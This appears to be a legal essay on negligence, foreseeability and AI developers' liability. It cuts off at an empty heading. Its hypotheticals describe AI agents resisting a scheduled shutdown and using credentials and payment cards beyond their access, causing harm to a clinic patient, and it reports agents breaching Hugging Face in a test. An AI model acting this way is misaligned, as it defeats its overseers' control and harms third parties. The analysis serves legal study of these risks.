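# Whether AI Developers Can Legally Foresee Self-Preserving and Resource-Seeking Behavior

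## The behavior and the legal question

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but only if a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen that kind of harm. Courts have argued for well over a century about how to apply that limit. It now matters to companies that build AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal, using software tools, with little human supervision. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts from the observation that such systems produce results that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate. A developer is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. One firm may be both.

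Some of these unplanned results follow a pattern. Instrumental behavior is action that an AI system takes because it helps with many possible goals. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would converge on similar intermediate ones. Self-preserving behavior keeps a system running or stops people from changing its goals. For example, an agent asked to copy a family's photographs to a new drive might cancel the computer's scheduled midnight shutdown so that it can finish. Resource-seeking behavior obtains computing power, credentials, money or access beyond what the system was given for the task. An agent looking for a cheap flight might find a saved card number that nobody had mentioned and use it to hold a few fares. Neither example requires the agent to have feelings or wishes. Both behaviors are instrumental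 because a running computer and a payment card would be just as useful for other tasks, such as filing a tax return.

Self-preserving and resource-seeking behavior is usually emergent, meaning that it arises from training without anyone having specified it. Emergent behavior can still be foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what somebody could have known at the time. The owner of a guard dog, for example, can foresee that it might bite someone without having specified whom. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an analysis of US negligence law and AI agents, notes that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. But even a behavior that surprised everyone in one model is a known possibility for the next.

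Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, goes further and argues that a developer that should have foreseen the general nature of a harm is probably responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if it could not have foreseen the specific harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took a similar view in a statement on how English law would treat harm from AI, published on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Taskforce defined AI as technology that is autonomous, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs among the difficulties the Taskforce traced to that autonomy. The Taskforce still thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous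 acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). If unpredictable outputs were enough to defeat a claim, hardly anyone could ever be liable for what an AI system does. The statement does not bind any court, and few courts anywhere have ruled on the point.

### The clinic case

In a hypothetical case, a shipping company pays a developer for the use of an AI agent and tells the agent to clear a backlog of computing jobs. The agent runs short of capacity, so it uses a credential it has come across to take capacity on another company's servers. It also prevents the shipping company from stopping it as scheduled. A medical clinic relies on the same servers, and its booking system goes down. A patient is treated late as a result and suffers an injury. Nobody instructed the agent to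 take the capacity (resource-seeking behavior) or to prevent the stop (self-preserving behavior).

There are four losses:

- Property or data: the agent's jobs overwrite files on the servers.
- The server company's revenue: it cannot sell capacity that the agent is using.
- The clinic's costs: it pays for overtime and a temporary booking system.
- Bodily injury: the patient's condition worsens during the delay.

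Negligence law treats these differently. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases, as Choi explains, and money losses that result from a physical injury, such as the patient's lost wages, are treated the same way. US courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from physical damage, because they fear unlimited liability. A minority allow such claims where some identifiable limit exists. In England, a claimant seeking to recover pure economic loss needs a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility toward it, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a summary of the Taskforce's draft of January 2026. The clinic has never dealt with the developer or the shipping company, so its claim for overtime costs looks weak in either country. The overwritten files are harder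 to classify, since courts disagree about whether data alone is property.

This produces an awkward result, because the server company is closest to what the agent did, but its lost revenue is among the weakest kinds of loss. The patient suffered the strongest kind but is the furthest removed from the agent's actions. Abungu's hypothetical avoids this problem by using a hospital's scheduling agent, which wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Anyone who builds a tool for scheduling surgery knows that its mistakes can kill, whereas the agent in the clinic case had no medical task.

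### What the patient must prove

US courts generally divide a negligence claim into five elements, and foreseeability is relevant to three of them. Some formulations group the elements differently. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, jurors decide only whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. English courts use much the same elements as the five-part American list.

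The first element is duty, which means the developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward this person or a class of people that includes them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies owe a general duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and in most US states foreseeability is part of that decision, though a few states have moved it to later stages. In the patient's case, the parties will argue over whether people who depend on a stranger's servers belong to the class owed a duty.

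The next element is breach, which means falling short of the standard of care, or what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A jury usually decides this by weighing how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available. In the clinic case, those might include limits on which credentials the agent can use, or a stop control that it cannot reach. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable at this stage. In an example Abungu borrows, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

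Factual cause is the element where foresight plays no part. It depends on whether the patient would have suffered the injury even if the developer had been careful. A developer that concedes it was careless can still win on this element if the precaution it skipped would not have stopped the agent.

The next requirement is remoteness, which US courts call proximate cause or scope of liability. It limits liability to harm sufficiently connected to the risk that made the conduct careless. Abungu writes that a claim may fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of risk. The developer in the clinic case would make all three arguments. It might also argue that the agent's own conduct was an intervening act, a later event that breaks the link between carelessness and harm. Choi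 finds that argument much less persuasive than the others. In its draft, the Taskforce accepted that a system could break the link by learning new behaviors, but predicted that courts would be slow to agree.

The last element of negligence is damage, so risky conduct alone is not actionable, however reprehensible. If the agent had taken the capacity on a night when demand was low and nobody had lost anything, there would be no negligence claim.

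### What the developer knew or should have known

Courts assess foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time of the conduct, and they try to exclude hindsight. For an AI developer, that time depends on which conduct is challenged. The patient's lawyers might object to how the developer trained the model, to inadequate testing, to the release, or to the decision to keep supplying the agent after warnings came in. These happen at different dates, and more evidence counts when the date is later. Software also changes after sale, and A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that a company building an application on top of a model is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has already been issuing updates to address risks of harm.

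The standard is also objective. In Choi's account, every AI modeler, from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert, has to know what a reasonably prudent modeler would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Matching the rest of the industry is not enough if the whole industry is too lax. But Choi adds that the reasonable modeler need not incorporate cutting-edge research, especially research not yet well established in practice. It is unclear how far that limit protects a developer here, because it fits a developer who declines to adopt an experimental safety technique much better than one who is unaware of a danger the same literature describes.

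Section 5B of the *Civil Liability Act 2002* in the Australian state of New South Wales, reproduced in Mondaq's *Section 5B(1) of the Civil Liability Act*, defines a foreseeable risk as one of which the person "knew or ought to have known". The risk must also be "not insignificant", and a reasonable person would have to have taken precautions against it. Either actual knowledge ("knew") or constructive knowledge ("ought to have known") is enough to make a risk foreseeable. A developer's actual knowledge includes what was in its test logs, what its staff had warned about and what it had published. Its constructive knowledge is what it would have learned had it read and tested as a reasonable developer would.

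Constructive knowledge, meaning what a developer ought to have known, matters for AI because much of what anyone can know about a model depends on whether someone has investigated it. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the foreseeability of AI harms depends largely on the due diligence of the system's creators, who currently have reasons not to do it. If only actual knowledge counted, the developer that tested least would be the safest from suit. A constructive knowledge standard removes that advantage in principle, but the plaintiff would still have to show what proper testing would have found, and the developer has the model, the logs and most of the experts.

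### Released products and internal tests

Much of the public record concerns harm that occurs while a developer is testing a model on its own premises, rather than after a customer has started using it, the situation discussed so far. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of each. In the testing example, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. In the customer example, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, though the possibility was arguably foreseeable. The best-known real case occurred during testing. According to Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in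 July 2026, and most of the activity came from a research model never meant for release.

In this version of the clinic case, the developer has released nothing, and the backlog is a test task set by its own staff. The patient's injury is the same, but the developer's legal position is worse in several respects. There is no shipping company to share the blame for poor supervision. The developer chose the task, the tools and the safeguards, which in a test may be deliberately weak. And if the test was meant to find out whether the agent would exceed its access, the developer can hardly claim that nobody had thought of the possibility. It can still argue that it expected its containment to hold, which would shift the dispute toward the quality of the containment. Product-liability law deals with defective goods that someone has supplied, so it fits this version badly, and the claim would rest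 more on negligence.

In later claims about released products, test incidents are also evidence of what the developer knew. They are good evidence that a model can behave in a certain way, but weaker evidence of how likely a released version is to do it, because the developer will answer that the released version had safeguards the tested one lacked. The strength of that answer depends on whether anyone tested the safeguards.

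### Which risk, to whom, and from when

Most of the elements come back to how one describes the risk. Plaintiffs, as Abungu observes, frame it in general terms, and defendants point to the particular chain of events. For the clinic case the descriptions run roughly like this, from broad to narrow:

1. An AI agent may cause harm.
2. An agent pursuing a goal may exceed its authorized access or interfere with attempts to stop it.
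3. An agent short of computing power may take it from another company's servers and disrupt services that people depend on.
4. This agent would use this credential, take down this clinic's bookings and delay this patient's treatment.

Everyone could have foreseen the first, but it is too vague for a developer to know what to guard against. The fourth is so detailed that nobody could have foreseen it, and if courts required that much detail, few negligence claims of any kind would succeed. The main dispute is over the second and third. Under section 5G of the New South Wales Act, a person is aware of an obvious risk if aware of its "type or kind", even without knowing its precise nature, extent or manner of occurrence. That rule concerns injured people, however, and extends to developers only by analogy.

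The second description differs from the third in more than breadth, because it covers only what the agent does, while the third adds what happens to other people. The Taskforce wrote of "acts of the kind in question", whereas Choi and US courts in proximate cause cases consider the general nature of the harm. A developer might have had good reason to expect unauthorized access but little reason to think of harm to a hospital patient. Research on instrumental behavior is mostly about the acts.

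It also matters who could foresee the risk. The shipping company knew about the backlog and the scheduled stop, but perhaps nothing about how such agents behave under pressure. The developer probably knew about that behavior but not about the backlog or the stop. The Taskforce thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses, given how many uses there are. In the clinic case, however, the use was ordinary and the problem was the behavior. If instrumental behavior does help with many different goals, a developer can expect it without guessing the customer's task.

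The legal question is which description of the risk must have been foreseeable, whether to a reasonable developer or a reasonable deployer, and from what date. The date alone could decide a case. A developer that released its agent in June 2026 could not have known about the Hugging Face intrusion at the time, but if it was still supplying the same agent that September, it would very likely have known about it by then.

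## What duty and remoteness tests require a developer to foresee

Most of the law on how broadly to describe a risk comes from cases about fireworks, furnace oil and children playing with lamps. Courts apply it to both duty and remoteness. In the United States, a judge decides duty and a jury usually decides remoteness, so the same argument about foreseeability can end a case early or go to trial, depending on which of the two it concerns.

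### Duty to a distant stranger

The best-known American case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to pull him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and full of fireworks, which exploded. The explosion knocked over some scales many feet away, and they struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting on the platform.

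New York's highest court dismissed her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that carelessness is always carelessness toward somebody. The guards may have wronged the package's owner, but nothing about the package suggested danger to a woman standing far away, so they broke no duty to her. Cardozo thought she would have lost even if a guard had thrown the package down on purpose. The court later denied a rehearing in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), even assuming that she had stood closer, because nobody knew the package held explosives.

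Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes the world a duty not to create unreasonable danger. A driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. Andrews limited liability through proximate cause, under which courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, which he called "practical politics". Under New York's rule on fires, for example, a man whose house was burned down by a railroad's sparks could recover, but a neighbor whose house caught fire from his could not. Andrews wanted courts to consider distance in time and space, the number of intervening causes, and what a prudent person would have foreseen.

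The patient in the clinic case is even further from the developer than Palsgraf was from the guards. But the guards had no idea what was in the package, whereas a developer may know a good deal about the agent it supplies. Cardozo allowed that someone who releases a force known to be destructive may still be liable when it takes an unexpected path. He left open whether a person whose carelessness threatened only a minor property interest is liable when it unforeseeably causes bodily injury, a question the clinic case raises directly.

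The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose Restatements summarize US common law and often influence it, takes a view closer to Andrews's. Under section 7 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. Judges may make exceptions for whole classes of cases on grounds of principle or policy, but in comment j the Institute advises them not to base these exceptions on foreseeability, which depends on the facts of each case and so is for the jury to decide. Abungu reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty analysis, and that New Mexico and Kentucky have since followed.

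In a 2011 study that Abungu summarizes, the law professor Jonathan Cardi reviewed case law from every US jurisdiction and found very few courts that decide duty without considering foreseeability. Courts disagree about what must be foreseeable. They split roughly equally among the harm, harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, and foreseeability in general. Most examine the particular plaintiff's injury. Others identify a class of risk and then decide whether the injury fits into it, which tends to make them consider the particular facts again. Only a handful consistently consider only whether the conduct created some general range of danger. Abungu wants courts to adopt this last, categorical approach for AI agents, and thinks little has changed since Cardi's study.

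The patient would probably establish a duty in a state that assesses foreseeability categorically, where the judge would consider whether supplying agents that can access external computer systems creates a general danger to people. In a state that examines the particular injury, the judge would consider whether late treatment at a clinic was a foreseeable result of an agent clearing a shipping company's backlog. That judge could dismiss the claim before the patient's lawyers had seen any test logs, which would be much worse for the patient than losing before a jury.

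The lack of a contract between the patient and the developer does not by itself rule out a duty. US courts have held since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) that a manufacturer can owe a duty to people other than its customer. English courts start from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbors. In unfamiliar situations, they also reason by analogy from recognized duties and consider whether the parties were closely enough connected and whether a duty would be fair.

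### Lost money

A claim for lost money alone seldom succeeds just because the loss was foreseeable. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors digging up a road cut the power to a factory for about fourteen hours, spoiling the metal in its furnace. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The court awarded nothing for the £1,767 in profit on four more batches the factory could have processed during the outage, although that loss was also foreseeable.

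The US Supreme Court had ruled similarly in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. That company could not recover damages because it had a contract with the ship's owner but no property interest in the ship. The clinic is in much the same position because it pays to use servers that someone else owns.

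California's highest court reached the same result more recently in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground storage field drove thousands of people out of their homes in Los Angeles for months, and local businesses sued for lost trade. Losing trade when customers move away is highly foreseeable, but the court rejected the claims, largely because it saw no workable way of deciding which businesses would qualify. So a developer would probably not have to pay for the clinic's overtime even if it could have predicted the full amount.

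### The kind of harm

English remoteness law used to be much harsher on defendants. In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores dropped a plank into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark, ignited petrol vapor and destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, but the judges held the charterers liable because some damage to the ship was foreseeable and the fire resulted directly from the carelessness.

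The rule lasted forty years. In 1951 the crew of a freighter, the *Wagon Mound*, carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbor. According to the case brief *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock Eng. Co., Ltd*, the ship lay about 600 feet from a wharf where workers were welding. The oil drifted over, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. At trial the wharf's owner insisted that the ship must have spilled petrol, solely because the spill had burned. The judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

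The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, abandoned *Polemis* in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. It held that a defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways. That damage was a foreseeable and direct result of the spill, but it did not help the owner recover for the fire. The Privy Council reasoned that if the same unforeseeable fire had damaged two people's property, it would be absurd to compensate only the one who also had some oil on a slipway. Because each kind of damage must be foreseeable in its own right, the patient in the clinic case gains nothing from showing that the developer should have foreseen the overwritten files.

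Two years later, the House of Lords showed how generous the new test could be in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by a panel that included two judges from *The Wagon Mound*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with four lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore, and the younger one knocked it into the hole. Escaping paraffin vaporized and exploded, sending flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

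The Scottish courts had dismissed the boy's claim for that reason, but all five judges in the House of Lords allowed it. Burns were foreseeable, so it did not matter that his were far worse than anyone would have predicted or that they came about in a freakish way. Lord Guest reasoned that it was foreseeable that the boys would play with the lamp, that it might tip over and break, and that the paraffin might spill and catch fire. An explosion was merely another way for paraffin to burn someone. Lord Reid's remark that the lamp was a known source of danger that "behaved in an unpredictable way" is probably the most useful sentence for a plaintiff suing an AI developer.

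*Doughty v Turner*, decided nine months after *Hughes*, is the developer's best case. A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Someone accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Two workers went over to look, and nobody thought there was any danger. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people. Later experiments by Imperial Chemical Industries showed that, at that heat, this type of cover always released water, which turned to steam. British and American factories had used such covers for more than twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

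In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the plaintiff's lawyer argued that a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable and that the chemical eruption was just a dramatic splash. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Two judges treated the eruption as different in kind from a splash. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned more narrowly that splashes traveled only about a foot and that the employer's duty concerning them was to avoid splashing people. Since nobody had splashed the plaintiff, the employer had not broken that duty.

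The two outcomes are hard to reconcile by looking at the injuries, since in both cases the burns came from the hot or flammable liquid that had made the situation dangerous. *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, a case digest, lists the decision as doubted by the Privy Council in 2004. The state of knowledge distinguishes the cases more convincingly. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but the cover's potential to erupt was unknown at the time. An identical accident a year after the experiments would have been a different case because the risk would have been known.

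In *Doughty*, Diplock also rejected the broadest way of describing a risk. The trial judge had found for the plaintiff because everyone knew that *some* substances would explode in such heat, so the employer should have made sure none fell in. Diplock replied that this reasoning would make the factory liable for using its furnace however careful it was. A developer could give the same answer to a plaintiff who argues only that AI systems are known to do unexpected things.

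In *Tremain v Pike* (1969), a farm worker caught Weil's disease, a rare infection carried in rats' urine, on a farm with a rat problem. The judge held that the farmers had not been careless, and that the disease would have been too remote even if they had been. Rat bites and food poisoning were foreseeable, but Weil's disease was so uncommon that he treated it as different in kind. If he had described the risk as illness from contact with rats, which is no broader than "burns" in *Hughes*, the disease would have fallen within it.

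The difficulty is most obvious in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), where judges at successive levels described the same risk differently. According to Law Gazette's *Tort*, an abandoned boat lay on council land beside a block of flats for over two years. It looked sound but was rotten. Two boys, aged 14 and 13, propped it up with a car jack and wood to repair it, and it fell on the older one and paralyzed him. The council accepted that it should have removed the boat because children might fall through the planks. *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998) records that the appeal judges found the council negligent but not liable, because they saw jacking up a boat as quite different from playing on one. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award. It described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and noted how ingenious children are at finding mischief.

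Building Law Monthly's *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained* concludes from the case that judges should look at the circumstances in front of them and not give too much weight to similar precedents. This is sensible advice, but it gives a developer's lawyers little help in predicting which description a court will choose.

American courts mostly reach similar results. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room with an open-flame heater. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, igniting the fumes and causing an explosion that killed him. Mississippi's highest court upheld the award against his employer. Using gasoline near a flame is dangerous because something may ignite it, even though nobody could have foreseen the rat. Abungu cites two other decisions in which courts held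 the harm foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger's train in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander when people came to remove the taxi.

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the American Law Institute's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because the gun might go off, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. In both the United States and England, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its exact manner and its extent usually need not be. Neither section 29 nor the English cases give a formula for deciding what counts as a kind of harm.

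Judges do seem to consider whether a precaution the defendant should have taken anyway would have prevented the actual harm. In *Jolley* the council only had to remove the boat, as it should have done anyway. In *Hughes* somebody had to stay behind during the tea break. Describing the risk broadly seems less unfair when the same easy step would have prevented both the expected and the unexpected harm. This does not explain every decision, since a careful crew in Sydney would have prevented both the fouling and the fire. But it helps the patient, because restricting which credentials the agent can use would have protected both the server company's files and the clinic's bookings.

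### How likely the harm must be

A harm can be foreseeable but too unlikely to require precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman in the road about 100 yards away. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords held that the cricket club could foresee such an injury, but that a reasonable person could ignore a risk that small.

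A second case from the *Wagon Mound* spill qualifies this. Owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim, reported in Lloyd's Law Reports as *Miller Steamship Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Overseas Tankship (U.K.), Ltd* (1966) and generally known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. This time the trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held that this was enough, because a properly qualified engineer would have known of a real risk and would not have dismissed it as far-fetched. There was also no reason to take the risk, since discharging the oil was unlawful and wasted the oil. *Bolton* therefore protects a defendant that has a valid reason for not removing a small risk, such as the trouble or expense involved. That weighing of costs and benefits is part of the breach inquiry.

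So one spill led to two opposite conclusions about whether a fire was foreseeable, because the evidence differed. In the first case, the wharf's owner had good reason not to prove that people knew oil could burn on water. Its own workers had kept welding over the oil, and in New South Wales at that time, a plaintiff's own carelessness defeated the claim completely. The shipowners did not have this problem and proved more. A finding that an agent's behavior was unforeseeable will likewise rest only on the evidence in that lawsuit, and a plaintiff who proves more may get a different result.

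According to the *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* summary, foreseeability is not a fixed point on the scale of probability. A low rate per task can also be misleading for AI agents. If customers run an agent a million times a day, something it does once in a million runs will happen about once a day. The cricket club in *Bolton* could expect a ball in the road every five years or so. A developer that released its agent to everyone would be unwise to rely on *Bolton* by quoting the rate for a single run. It would do better to argue that most such incidents harm nobody, and that the risk of a *serious injury* remained tiny even at that scale.

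### Whether the agent's own choice breaks the chain

The developer may argue that the agent's own decision to take the credential was an intervening act. California now bars this argument by statute, but most places have no such law. Lord Reid accepted in *Hughes* that "a new and unexpected factor" could replace the defendant's carelessness as the cause of an accident. His example came from an earlier case about a tea urn that scalded some children. If a falling ceiling had knocked the urn over, the canteen manager's failure to move the children out of the way would not have been the cause of the accident.

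If the complaint is that the developer failed to stop an agent from taking more access than it was given, the agent's doing so is hardly comparable to a falling ceiling. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) covers both forces of nature and the independent acts of other people, and again limits liability to the harms whose risk made the conduct wrongful. An owner who negligently leaves a building unlocked cannot treat a burglary as an intervening act if burglary is the reason for locking it. The analogy with an agent is imperfect because section 34 assumes that the intervening cause is independent of the defendant. A burglar has his own purposes and is not the owner's creation, whereas the developer trained the agent and determined much of its behavior. That difference favors the patient. The developer would need to show that it was careless about something else, such as billing software,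 and that the agent's behavior had no connection to that carelessness.

English law on people who escape from custody offers a closer comparison. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders were on a training exercise on an island. Their three supervising officers went to bed, and the young men escaped in one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held, on assumed facts, that the officers could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care. The young men's situation resembles that of an AI agent under weak supervision. The officers had control over them, several had escaped before, and nearby boats were the obvious way off the island.

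Lord Reid said in *Dorset Yacht* that where a human act links the carelessness to the damage, that act must have been very likely, not merely a foreseeable possibility. Applied to an AI agent's acts, this condition would raise the required probability well above the "real risk" of *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. There is a good reason not to apply it. Courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's free choice, particularly when the other person is legally responsible and could be sued instead, but an agent cannot be sued. Lord Diplock's reasoning in the same case creates a second difficulty, because he confined the duty to owners whose property was close enough for the escapers to damage while getting away. An agent with the right credential can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next room, so a developer can infer little from distance about who is in danger.

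The rule on animals is a useful comparison because a dog's decision to bite does not relieve its owner of responsibility. At common law, the keeper of an ordinary domestic animal is strictly liable, meaning liable even if not careless, if the keeper knew or had reason to know that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind and that tendency caused the harm. An owner who knows that a dog bites is therefore strictly liable for its bites, but may not be strictly liable if a visitor trips over the dog while it sleeps. By analogy, a developer whose tests show that its agent evades shutdown does not automatically know that the agent also takes other people's credentials.

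Treating agents as animals raises several problems. Most basically, the rule replaces negligence with strict liability, and no court can extend it to software merely because the comparison is appealing. The rule also requires an *abnormal* tendency. If all capable agents tend to exceed their access, no individual agent is abnormal in doing so, and the developer would escape strict liability because the problem was so common. English legislation partly avoids this. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords held the owners of horses strictly liable after the animals bolted from a field and hit a car, since horses do behave like that in particular circumstances, such as when badly frightened. An agent that exceeds its access only when it runs short of capacity would fit that reasoning rather well, but the statute is about animals. Finally, a developer runs many copies of the same model,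 so what it learns from one copy is informative about all of them, whereas a dog owner learns about only one dog.

The children in *Hughes* and *Jolley* may be a better comparison than any of these, although neither case is usually read as being about intervening acts. In both, the defendants left equipment within reach of resourceful boys who could not be trusted to use it properly, and they were liable even though they had not foreseen exactly what the boys would do with it. A credential left unguarded around an AI agent is not so different from the unguarded ladder and lamp in *Hughes*. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Lord Morris relied in *Hughes* on "common experience and knowledge" of children. Judges have no such experience of AI agents, so a plaintiff would have to provide evidence of how they behave.

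### The clinic case under three descriptions

The broadest description of the risk in the clinic case is that software causes harm. In England, *Doughty* is good authority against a description this vague, because the employer's awareness that some substances explode did not make that explosion foreseeable. In the United States, a court using a categorical approach to duty might accept a description nearly this general at the duty stage. The patient would still have to persuade the jury on proximate cause, and the risk that software causes harm is too general for section 29, which requires a definite risk that made the developer's conduct wrongful.

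A narrower description is that an agent exceeds its authority and damages third-party systems. This is about as specific as "burns from a lamp" or "children meddling with a boat", and it suggests precautions that a developer could take. If the developer had no good reason at the time to expect such behavior, it is in the position of the factory in *Doughty*. If it did, the agent looks much more like the lamp in *Hughes*, and it does not help the developer that nobody could have predicted which system the agent would enter or how.

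This description covers only harm to computers, but under *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* the patient must show that *bodily injury* was foreseeable too. The patient would try to do this step by step, as Lord Guest did. An agent short of capacity may take it from other servers, which may then fail. Many organizations, including clinics, depend on other people's servers, and a clinic that loses its bookings may treat somebody late. The last step is not obscure, because the WannaCry computer worm led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments in 2017. The developer would answer that an event can be unlikely even if each step is easy to imagine. One of the Australian judges in *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* complained of improbability "heaped upon improbability", and the clinic case has at least as many steps. This argument is stronger for a developer whose agent worked on a few isolated machines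 than for one that connected its agent to the open internet.

The narrowest description of the risk is that this particular agent would take this particular credential and block this particular stop. No developer could have foreseen that, and under *Hughes*, *Jolley* and *United Novelty* no developer has to. The developer's lawyers would argue for this description mainly in US states that examine the particular injury at the duty stage. They might have more success with a somewhat broader description that treats taking credentials and resisting a stop as separate kinds of behavior. The timing of each loss would then matter, because if the agent had stopped on schedule, the files it had already overwritten would still be gone, but the outage might have ended an hour before the patient arrived. Evidence that the developer knew about shutdown resistance would therefore help the patient's claim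 but not the server company's claim for its lost files.

If the judge or jury accepts that it was foreseeable for an agent to exceed its authority and damage outside systems, the results for the four losses are roughly as follows.

| Loss | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten files | Recoverable if the court treats the change to the disks as property damage | The same question, on which courts have disagreed |
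| Server company's lost revenue | Recoverable only to the extent that it follows from damage to the company's own property | Usually the same; a minority of states may allow more |
| Clinic's overtime and temporary system | Almost certainly not recoverable | Very unlikely in most states |
| Patient's injury | Recoverable if a duty exists and bodily injury was foreseeable | A jury question where duty is categorical; at risk of early dismissal elsewhere |

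The overwritten files could support a claim for more than their own value. In *Spartan Steel* the factory recovered its lost profit on the metal that the power cut had spoiled. If overwriting files counts as damage to the server company's disks, the company could by the same logic recover the revenue it lost while restoring the files, though not the revenue it lost because the agent was occupying its machines. American cases show how uncertain it is that overwriting files counts as damage. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that losing data and the use of computers was physical damage, but a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for negligence.

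The choice of country affects the order of the patient's argument as much as its substance. An English judge would decide duty, breach and remoteness in a single judgment after hearing all the evidence, unless the developer had the claim struck out first. In an American state that has followed the Restatement, the patient would get to a jury by showing that reasonable people could disagree about whether the injury came from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. In either place, the patient would need to show both that agents were known to take access they had not been given and that disrupting shared servers was known to endanger people. The second is relatively easy to show, but the first depends on what the developer had read or tested, or ought to have known, by the date of its conduct.

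## When courts have treated published science as notice of a risk

Scientists often describe a danger decades before anyone protects people from it, so a court deciding whether a defendant was negligent must pick a date from which a reasonable defendant would have known of the danger. For industrial noise, an English judge chose 1963, although the surgeon Thomas Barr had studied deafness in Glasgow boilermakers in 1886. For asbestos, a US court let a jury date that knowledge to the 1930s, more than thirty years before the date the manufacturers proposed. The difference has more to do with who the defendants were and what they could reasonably have done, and the number of publications does not explain it.

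### One article or one textbook

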